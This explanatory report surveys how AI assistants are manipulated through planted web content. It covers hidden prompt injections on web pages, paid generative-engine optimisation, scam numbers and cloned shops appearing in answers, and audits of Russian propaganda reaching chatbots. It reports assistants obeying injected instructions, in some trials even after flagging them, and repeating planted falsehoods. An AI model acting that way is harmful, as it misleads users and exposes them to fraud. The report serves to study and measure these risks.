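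Plain text probably did worst because most injections are hidden from visitors, and converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows they are hidden. The instruction then looks like any other sentence. The rates for the two longest forms were low partly because some models failed on the many pages that were too long for them. In six trials, the model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

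If an assistant read random web pages as plain text, about eight in every million would contain an injection, and the assistant would follow one injection for roughly every three million pages it read. Real assistants read pages selected by a search, which could raise or lower the rate. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular websites, but job, shopping and web-hosting sites had higher rates even among popular sites.

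Many of the instructions that assistants obeyed would not deceive anyone, because a person who asks for a summary and gets random numbers will notice. The scan found thousands of attempts, and the laboratory trials produced altered answers, but neither identified a user who was harmed.

### Google's search

In April 2026, Google published results from its own search of Common Crawl for common injection phrases. It used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, then finished with human review. Google published categories and examples but no totals, so its results can't confirm the figure of eight pages per million.

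Many of the injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners asked assistants to add relevant context to their summaries, which Google considers benign. Others tried to get assistants to promote their business over competitors, and one of these instructions seemed to come from automated marketing software. Some tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

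Google labelled two remaining categories malicious: attempts to steal data and attempts to damage the user's computer. It found few attempts to steal data. It judged both kinds of attack unsophisticated and mostly the work of individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. It saw no significant number of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without a starting number, the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. The category covers theft and damage rather than promotion, so the rise is weak evidence about attempts to change what assistants recommend. Google expects injections to become more common and more sophisticated, because assistants can now do more and attackers can automate their work.

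### What a search for phrases misses

Both searches looked for text that resembles an instruction to a machine, so they would miss a false review or a blog post that dates the lighthouse to 1702. To count planted claims like these, someone would have to establish whether each statement is true, who wrote it and why. The searches therefore measured the type of planted content that was least effective in the SearchGEO test.

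Common Crawl also misses most social media because it skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google names LinkedIn, Facebook and X among the gaps and plans to study them separately. The archive may hold little of Reddit too, since Reddit blocks simple automated requests, as Zhang and colleagues found when they built their test. The 2% share for comments could therefore be far too low for the web as a whole.

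Khodayari and colleagues list further gaps, including disguised wording, other languages, text inside images, and websites that show an injection only to AI systems. They call their count a lower bound for explicit instructions.

The evidence on planted claims comes from individual cases. Some show only that somebody tried to influence an assistant. Others show that the assistant's answer was altered, and very few show that a user lost something as a result.

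### The Apollo-9 wristband

The fullest account of a planted claim working on commercial assistants comes from the staged test of the Apollo-9, the invented fitness tracker. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed the test on 15 March 2026 in an annual programme that exposes business misconduct. Huanqiu published the broadcaster's written version as *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告* ("3·15 Gala exposé: someone is 'poisoning' AI, and the answer you searched for may be an advertisement").

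In a test for CCTV's reporters, an industry insider bought software that writes and publishes promotional articles and used it to advertise the Apollo-9 as a health wristband. Its invented features included a sensor based on quantum entanglement.

The insider first published two articles. Two hours later, a chatbot that was asked about the Apollo-9 relied on one of them, repeating the invented features and recommending the wristband for older people and health enthusiasts. As in the New York University Abu Dhabi experiment, the question contained the invented term.

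The next step was harder because the Apollo-9 had to compete with many real wristbands. Over three days the insider published 11 articles posing as expert tests, industry rankings and a user's review, then asked for a health wristband recommendation without naming a product. Two chatbots placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their recommendations. A shopper who had never heard of it could have received the same answer.

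Later accounts do not clearly separate the two steps. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that two models recommended the wristband within hours, and Bi and colleagues mention several chatbots. CCTV's text does not name the chatbots or give the number tried.

Cheng reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, while Alibaba said such techniques had not affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply doesn't settle whether Qwen's answers were affected, because a model with intact reasoning can still give false answers if its search returns false articles.

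The demonstration altered real answers, but the Apollo-9 was an invented product. CCTV also had reasons to make the danger look dramatic. The China Media Project, which analyses Chinese media, describes the broadcast as part of a coordinated official campaign about AI risks, in which "poisoning" can also refer to hostile political influence. This is a reason to be cautious about CCTV's broader account, but the result itself is plausible given Guerra and colleagues' results with invented subjects.

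### Companies that sell a place in the answer

The software in CCTV's test is part of an open trade in generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing or placing content so that AI answers use or cite it. Some of this work is honest. For example, the café by the lighthouse helps its visitors when it publishes its correct opening hours in a form that assistants can easily read. But if the owner poses as a customer on a forum to praise the scones, that is undisclosed promotion, even if the praise is accurate.

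One GEO seller told a CCTV reporter that his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any AI platform. He added that the company had to keep publishing new articles because the assistants changed every week and the rankings changed with them. His point about constant publishing fits Chen and Koudas's finding that much of a page's citation advantage fades within weeks. The China Media Project reports prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) for three months and says the services are sold on ordinary shopping sites.

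The operator of the software, whom CCTV identified only as Li, agreed that planting false material was improper but said businesses wanted to do it themselves while hoping nobody else would. A company that leads its market only in Beijing might claim to be first in North China. Others paid to plant damaging material about a competitor. The trade also supports websites that charge a few dozen yuan to publish an article, and Li said some of them publish hundreds a day.

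Marketers outside China also use GEO. Zhang and colleagues cite some who say it has raised their customers' profits, but describe the evidence as anecdotal. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found were also real businesses seeking favourable mentions. Market figures don't show how much of the trade is deceptive. For example, Caixin Global quotes a forecast that GEO will be worth $7.3 billion by 2031, but the forecast doesn't separate honest work, such as publishing accurate opening hours, from deceptive work, such as inventing reviews.

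Caixin's August 2026 report describes the same service aimed at investors. An executive at a leading GEO company told Caixin that listed companies meet their public relations firms and GEO sellers before publishing their earnings. The sellers check how AI assistants answer questions investors are likely to ask, then publish material that supports the company's preferred account. Some clients want to make bad news about themselves less prominent, while others want to spread bad news about a competitor. The service costs about 50,000 yuan a quarter (roughly $7,000), or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month.

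Sellers guarantee that 80 to 90% of investors who ask an assistant about a company's earnings will receive the tailored version. That would require unusual control over the assistant's answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that answers to the same question often differ, although they studied ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity rather than Chinese assistants. Answers about a small company that few journalists follow might be easier to influence, and a seller might count any answer that contains a favourable phrase as a success.

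Caixin's evidence for the practice comes from people in the trade. Their accounts show that companies pay for attempts to change AI assistants' answers, but not that the answers changed, and the attempts may have little effect. The accounts also don't show that an investor lost money by relying on such an answer.

### Forums that noticed

r/biohackers is a Reddit forum about improving the body through supplements, drugs and other means. In June 2026, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, its moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy were secretly flooding the forum with posts so that AI chatbots would pick them up. According to a longer extract on Slashdot, the moderators had announced a ban on new posts about both subjects.

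Several online communities told Zhang and colleagues that they had been targeted in similar ways and had changed how they moderate. 404 Media reports that Wikipedia's editors have also noticed more promotional material from brands seeking visibility in AI tools.

These reports describe attempts at undisclosed promotion. Moderators can see that a supposedly satisfied customer is probably a salesperson, but they have a harder time telling whether the post is aimed at chatbots, the forum's own members, or both. The reports also don't show that an assistant repeated any of the posts. The Cornell Tech test on supplements makes this plausible, but it used simulated posts and an open-source research agent.

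The posts that moderators catch may also be the clumsiest. Zhang and colleagues recall an editor on Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history, which went undetected for more than a decade, until 2022. The hoax didn't involve AI, but it shows how long a falsehood that raises no suspicion can survive on a site that many volunteers check.

### False numbers for airlines

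A paid recommendation may lead someone to a mediocre wristband, but a fraudulent one puts them in contact with a criminal.

Aurascape, an AI security company, reported in December 2025 that scammers had planted false airline phone numbers across the web. Some were on hacked government and university websites, where a number would look more official. AI assistants then gave travellers these numbers for customer support and reservations. Gizmodo names Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the affected products and says anyone who called would reach the scammers.

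The case involves planted claims and altered answers outside a test. Aurascape, which sells protection against AI threats, believes it is the first real campaign of its kind. However, swindlers had placed false phone numbers in ordinary Google results for years, so some of the pages could have misled assistants without being written for that purpose. The reports explain how a caller could lose money but include no count of callers who did.

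### Shops that take the money

In June 2026, Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found a similar problem with online shops. ChatGPT's answers included links to fake versions of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm (Shah, 2026, *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*). The fake sites offered discounts of up to 80%, took customers' payment details and delivered nothing.

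Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that scammers exploited Russell & Bromley's disappearance as an independent retailer. That disappearance may have created something like a data void, since shoppers were still searching for the name. The article says the links exposed some users to fraud and theft of their payment details. This is closer to evidence of harm than the other cases, but users exposed to the fraud did not necessarily lose money, and there is no figure for losses.

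The counterfeit shops are real, but their owners are only suspected of trying to influence ChatGPT. Anna Jones of Ask Silver told *The Guardian* that someone might have "poisoned" the model on purpose. The scammers could instead have built the sites for people using ordinary search engines, without intending ChatGPT to pick them up.

In a larger test in November 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad, and what their regional websites were. The sample contained 6,795 answers, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to results reported by *The Verge* and later by Landymore (2026) in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying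 to Shop*.

Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site. If each assistant supplied a third of the sample, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site and about 5% recommended one.

These rates apply to Podqi's questions rather than to shopping in general. Questions about regional websites and about smaller brands, which have fewer genuine pages for a search to return, were especially likely to bring up risky sites. Podqi also defined risky sites broadly, to include both shops that impersonate a real retailer or revive a defunct one and sellers of imitation products, whose customers do receive a product.

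Podqi's figures measure manipulated answers only if someone set up the sites to influence assistants, and the test could not establish that. A shopper who enters card details on a counterfeit site loses the same money either way, but training a model to resist manipulation may not help if the assistant can't tell a real shop from a copy.

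## Has state propaganda changed what chatbots say?

Governments have political reasons to plant text for chatbots to repeat. In early 2025, researchers warned that a pro-Russian network called Pravda was publishing mainly for chatbots to read. Within two weeks, news outlets were reporting that chatbots repeated its falsehoods a third of the time. Later audits of state propaganda have found failure rates from 5% to 71%, mostly because they asked different questions and defined failure differently.

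### A large network with few readers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translate it automatically and republish it. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) dates its launch to April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early 2025 the sites targeted 49 countries. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, also traced it to TigerWeb.

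The network is usually said to publish 3.6 million articles a year. This estimate comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. The group identified 97 distinct sites, picked ten at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours. It then used the average, 213 articles per site, to estimate the whole network's output over a year. NewsGuard presents the result as the number of articles published in 2024, but the counts date from January and February 2025.

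The estimate is also very rough, because one Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample. Without that site, the estimate falls to about 2 million articles a year. If the sample had also included the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, the estimate would have been about 9 million. Output has probably grown since then. Pulse-Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, found up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 a day in 2024.

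Hardly anyone reads the sites directly. NewsGuard cites estimates of 955 visitors a month for one English-language site and 1,006 for another about NATO. The Russian state broadcaster RT gets about 14.4 million visits a month. The network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers.

### Was it written for machines?

The American Sunlight Project inferred from this mismatch that the intended readers might be machines. The sites are also awkward for people to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. The project called the suspected strategy LLM grooming, meaning the mass publication of propaganda to shape what language models say. It wrote that the network "may have been custom-built" for this purpose, but it also considered that the network might exist to saturate the internet in general, or to make claims seem true by repeating them from many apparent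 sources.

NewsGuard went further, saying it had "confirmed" the aim of influencing AI answers rather than human readers. Its most direct evidence of intent is a talk by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a round table there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The Pravda sites have republished some of Dougan's false stories, but NewsGuard doesn't show that he runs the sites or speaks for the people who do. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked Russian documents that set out a similar aim, to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war. These documents make the inference about Pravda more plausible, but they don't show why TigerWeb built it.

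A network with no readers could exist for reasons other than influencing chatbots. Copying and translating articles automatically costs little, and a contractor can show its client how many it has published. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### One answer in three

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published the best-known audit in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. For each claim, it gave every chatbot a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request intended to produce misinformation.

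Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.55%) repeated the false claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither. NewsGuard asked the ten chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, which had never been available in Ukraine. Six repeated the claim as fact, and one of those six cited three Pravda articles.

A few weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues tested NewsGuard's conclusion by putting 13 questions to four chatbots, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published Miller, Perry and Devine's *GEO for Geopolitics*, which tested claims from a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation poses as a human rights group and is under EU and US sanctions. That month, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, a collaboration with NewsGuard,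 compared chatbots with search engines.

Two audits from late 2026 chose their questions in nearly opposite ways. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots only on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) used thousands of questions generated automatically from both propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

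| Audit | Questions | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims; neutral, leading and malicious | 450 from 10 chatbots | 33.55% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim, 8% linked to Pravda |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 50 claims from one organisation, in 3 languages | 3,000 from 5 models | 16.6% served the propaganda, 52% rejected or debunked it |
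| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims; neutral and leading | 180 from 6 chatbots | About 75% debunked the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from 2 models | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 from 5 models | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

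### Why the figures differ

Most of these audits asked only about claims that propagandists were already spreading. As in the Abu Dhabi experiment, their percentages therefore apply only to people who have already come across the claim.

The choice of claims also determines how much reliable material the propaganda has to compete with. Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about well-known stories, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to Pravda. Links to Pravda appeared in 14 of 160 answers to five questions taken from NewsGuard's report, and in 20 of 160 answers to five questions that closely followed obscure details in pro-Kremlin stories. GDI used only subjects with little reliable coverage and got the highest rates of all. Carl Miller of Demos called the claims in his test "lurid". One was that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead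 soldiers in meat products, and a search on that subject is unlikely to return much serious reporting.

The selection of questions is a better explanation for why earlier audits overstated the problem than their small size, which Greene and Shapiro believe was the main reason. A small sample makes an estimate less certain but not systematically too high, and Alyukov and colleagues got 5% from only 416 answers. An earlier version of Greene and Shapiro's work, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), also criticises previous audits for constructing their questions opaquely. In Greene and Shapiro's own test, agreement with the propaganda was rarer still when the questions came from ordinary news.

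The wording of the questions matters too. A third of NewsGuard's prompts came from an imaginary user who wanted misinformation, and some of these included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard reported an overall rate of 33% but did not publish separate results for each type of prompt. The rate for the other 300 prompts could be anywhere from about 3%, if they produced only the ten false answers to ordinary questions that NewsGuard describes, to about 50%, if they produced all 151 false answers.

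Studies also differ in what they count as a failure. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that it had found only Russian state media reporting this and no independent confirmation. GDI counted that as repeating the claim. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed a falsehood, so the same answer would probably have passed their test.

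When Claude repeated a claim, it presented the claim as true in 28% of answers. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, did so in 48%. These answers made up about 20% of all Claude's answers on contested or false claims and 34% of Mistral's, much less than the 70% and 71% in the summary. The answers also varied when the same question was repeated. Asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral sometimes said that Russia controlled the village and sometimes that there was no evidence for it.

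The Demos figure also depends on what counts as a failure. In addition to the 16.6% of answers that served the propaganda, 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source. Counting these as failures would raise the rate to 47.5%. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, applied a different standard. It found that most chatbots gave users access to content from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). A chatbot can fail that test by quoting RT accurately, even if it then rebuts the article.

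### Which product, and in which language?

Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' public websites, which include each company's own system prompt and search tools. Demos tested the underlying models, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest attack success rate of any model in SafeSearch, so it poorly represents what people use now.

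The companies made this objection themselves. According to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, OpenAI replied that the model had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished the raw models in the study from its finished assistant, which has its own reasoning and checks. A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company has a team that looks for foreign influence operations, and that Claude is meant to present a wide range of perspectives. Google and xAI had not replied when the article appeared. The objection is fair, but other companies build products on these developer versions, and their customers may not get the protections that ChatGPT has.

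The evidence is mixed on whether the language of a question affects the answer. NewsGuard's Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, higher than in English. However, they counted refusals to answer as failures, so this figure isn't comparable with the 33%. ISD tested ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 and found pro-Kremlin narratives or links in 18% of answers, according to Riddle, which adds that the language of the question made little difference. The subject mattered more, as ISD found that questions about peace talks produced twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees.

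Chatbots also change from year to year. NewsGuard regularly audits how chatbots handle false claims in the news, most of which have no established connection to Pravda. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of non-answers fell from 31% to zero, as chatbots began to search the web instead of declining to respond. The share of answers that debunked the claim therefore rose too, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions chatbots did answer, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, so their accuracy did worsen, but the false share did not nearly double.

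Rates also varied widely between products. The Decoder reports that in the August 2025 round, Claude repeated 10% of the claims, Gemini 17%, and Perplexity almost half. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the average for 11 chatbots at more than 28% in January 2026. NewsGuard tested them again in May but did not announce an overall rate. Each of these rounds used only ten false claims, so a few unusually difficult ones could move the average by several points.

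### Compared with what?

A chatbot that debunks three-quarters of false claims should be judged against a search engine, which people would probably use instead. NPR tested both with questions about falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for instance, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots corrected the premise.

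NPR scored an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It scored an answer that did only some of these as muddled. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It added only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than nothing but may come too late for many readers.

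NPR compared chatbots with search engines on the worst failures, in which nothing challenged the false claim. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the claim uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines by this measure. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at roughly the same rate as the search results did, so they did better because of how they handled sources, not because they avoided those outlets.

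The test favored search engines by passing any results page with at least one good link, even if most people would have clicked on a different one. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their average failure rate. The test used only 15 claims, so small differences would mean little.

The AI summaries at the top of search results debunked most of the false claims, but less often than chatbots did, and they left claims unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most claims, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on about a dozen answers at most.

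Google said many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said its answers rely on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed questions that NPR passed on to Microsoft no longer produce a summary, which corrects those answers but makes the experiment harder to repeat. Anthropic and Meta described their continuing work on accuracy. Claude's failures contained state-aligned sources more often than its successes did, which suggests but does not prove that the sources contributed to the errors.

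### Did the flood cause the false answers?

An answer that repeats a Kremlin falsehood isn't evidence of where the chatbot got it, because Pravda copies its material and the same claim is usually available from RT, a Telegram channel or whoever first published it. NewsGuard acknowledges that blocking every Pravda site would leave the original sources in place. In its audit, 56 answers linked to false Pravda stories, some of which debunked the claim. At least 95 of the 151 false answers therefore contained no such link, although two of the ten chatbots never cite sources.

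A proper test would compare answers to the same questions with and without the network's pages. GDI tried something close to this by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. In 34 matched pairs of answers, the listed sites appeared in 30 of the searches without the list and in one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but the results don't suggest that removing the sites corrected the answers.

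Alyukov and colleagues propose data voids, rather than grooming, as the explanation for chatbots' references to Pravda. The references appeared almost only when a question matched an obscure story that reliable outlets had not covered, whereas successful grooming, they argue, should have produced them across all kinds of question. They add that someone trying to exploit gaps in coverage would concentrate on neglected subjects, but Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject.

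Alyukov and colleagues' argument works better against grooming through retrieved pages than through training data, because links can show what a chatbot retrieved but not what it learned in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of the 21 false answers in their test and never linked to Pravda. Those answers might have come from other websites, training data or hallucination. Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions and none made up web addresses.

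Flooding and data voids can also work together. A network that copies millions of articles will cover many subjects that nobody else does, even if no one planned it. When a chatbot searches for one of those subjects, it finds a Pravda page. Some answers clearly depended on the network. In four of the 416 answers, the chatbot used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot introduced a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump with the words "According to an article on Pravda EN".

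It remains unproven that the volume of content caused the effect. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, one page was often enough when nothing competed with it. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) examines an operation that spread its claims across connected sites, and counts 437 different links to its content in the answers. Spreading claims this way resembles the apparent agreement between sources that worked well in SearchGEO, but Demos did not compare it with a version in which only one site made the claim.

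*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, offers an explanation that doesn't require a covert network. Leading newspapers often charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read. A chatbot would therefore find more of the state's version of events even if no one had targeted it.

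Counting links can also understate Pravda's influence, because its stories spread through other websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* identified 919 outside websites that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. A chatbot that cites a page containing one of those links may be repeating a Pravda story while crediting a more reputable website.

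### Is the propaganda in the training data?

The Pravda links in the chatbots' answers in NewsGuard's audit suggest that the chatbots retrieved the propaganda through search. NewsGuard wrote mainly about "retrieved data", though it also discussed training. Some news reports, such as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), described the audit as proof that the propaganda had already entered the models themselves. Evidence about training has to come from the training data or from models tested without search.

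In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that the Common Crawl archive, from which many developers take training text, held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. But each edition of the archive contains roughly 2 billion pages, and developers filter the text before they use it.

DFRLab then tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. It gave the first sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the usual training for conversation, and let the model continue. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article from January 2023 about alleged American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although the archive held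 nearly 10,000 of its pages, so a page's presence in the archive does not guarantee that a model can reproduce it.

None of this shows that a model has learned from Pravda. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not test for them. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but its findings support this only for individual pieces of state media, not for the network. A model can also memorise an article without presenting its claims as true. For example, it can complete a famous lie from its first sentence and still identify it as false when asked.

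*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that state media can influence a model through training. The study compared a large Chinese-language training collection with news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, shared long passages with that news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere before it reached the collection.

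To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, a small older model, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, and general Chinese web text had the weakest. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer on whether China was an autocracy changed from yes to no. Because the researchers controlled the training, the experiment shows that the scripted articles caused these changes, at least in this model.

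The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they looked for the same pattern in the models' answers. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, with both answers translated into one language. The assistants judged the answer from the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer from the Chinese question about half the time, as expected by chance. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users.

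Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, the models' answers in that language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5, so the older models were not the only ones affected. These comparisons between countries are correlations, and Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies, taken alone, has other possible explanations, so they rely on the six together.

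The *Nature* study measured how favourable answers were to a government, whereas the Pravda audits counted specific falsehoods. China's government controls much of what its newspapers print and removes criticism, and the researchers consider the effect on foreign chatbots so far "indirect and unintentional". Pravda, by contrast, can add text to the web but can't remove the reporting that contradicts it. Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages that are scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Yet most of the audits of Pravda's influence asked their questions in English, which is abundant in training data and spoken in many countries.

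## How does this differ from an influence campaign run by bots?

The Pravda network's pages can change a chatbot's answer only when someone asks about a subject they cover. By contrast, the operators of a bot campaign use fake social media accounts to put posts in front of people who were looking at something else.

A bot is an account run by software, but many influence campaigns also use fake accounts that people run by hand. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) calls both "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people.

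### How a bot campaign reaches people

Suppose that instead of planting a claim on a blog, the café owner in Tarnwick sets up 50 fake accounts posing as residents or recent visitors. Some praise the scones in the town's Facebook group, and the rest like those posts and comment in agreement. Readers see what looks like the opinion of the whole town.

New accounts have few followers, so much of the work goes into getting posts seen. Feeds tend to favour posts that attract reactions, so campaigns fake reactions. Meta removed one network that originated in Israel and was probably a business with several clients. Its automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under its main accounts' posts. Campaigns also buy advertising. They gain most when real users share a post with their own followers, which operators can encourage but not control.

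AI by itself does little to help an influence campaign reach people. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps campaigns produce more text and translate it better, but that campaigns without a credible way to put that text in front of people will still "struggle getting it across".

### The two methods compared

| | Bot campaign | Planted content |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | The operators, by getting posts into people's feeds | The user, by asking a question |
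| Who appears to be speaking | Ordinary people, local news outlets or experts | The assistant, sometimes with a link to its source |
| What the attacker must control | Many accounts that look genuine and unconnected | Text on a page that the assistant retrieves |
| How cost grows with audience | More accounts or advertising, unless real users spread the posts | Almost no extra cost per question, but new work for each subject |
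| What traces are left | Public posts, account records, matching times, shared servers | A page that may look ordinary, and private answers that vary |
| Who can detect it | The platform, outside researchers, and AI companies whose models the operators use | The assistant's operator, the website's moderators, and outsiders who test the assistant |
| How reach is measured | Followers, views, likes and shares | The share of test questions whose answers contain the claim |
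| How it is stopped | Removing accounts, blocking advertisements, seizing web domains | Correcting or removing the page, dropping it from search, publishing better sources |

A bot campaign interrupts people, many of whom scroll past, while planted content reaches people who want an answer, sometimes just before they spend money or take a pill. But the attacker can't control who receives the planted content. The café owner, for example, can target one Facebook group with 50 accounts but can't make anyone ask an assistant where to eat lunch.

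A fake resident also has to seem real. A suspicious reader can open the profile, see that it is a month old and discount the praise. An assistant that repeats the praise may leave out such clues, as Reddit Answers often did.

The advertising cost per follower varies widely between influence campaigns. Meta reports that a network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, spent about $21,400 on advertisements, or 11 cents for each of its roughly 190,000 followers. A network from Russia spent $6,400 promoting a fake think tank, or $16 for each of its roughly 400 followers. A planted comment costs the same no matter how many AI answers it enters, but it can only reach people who ask an assistant about its subject.

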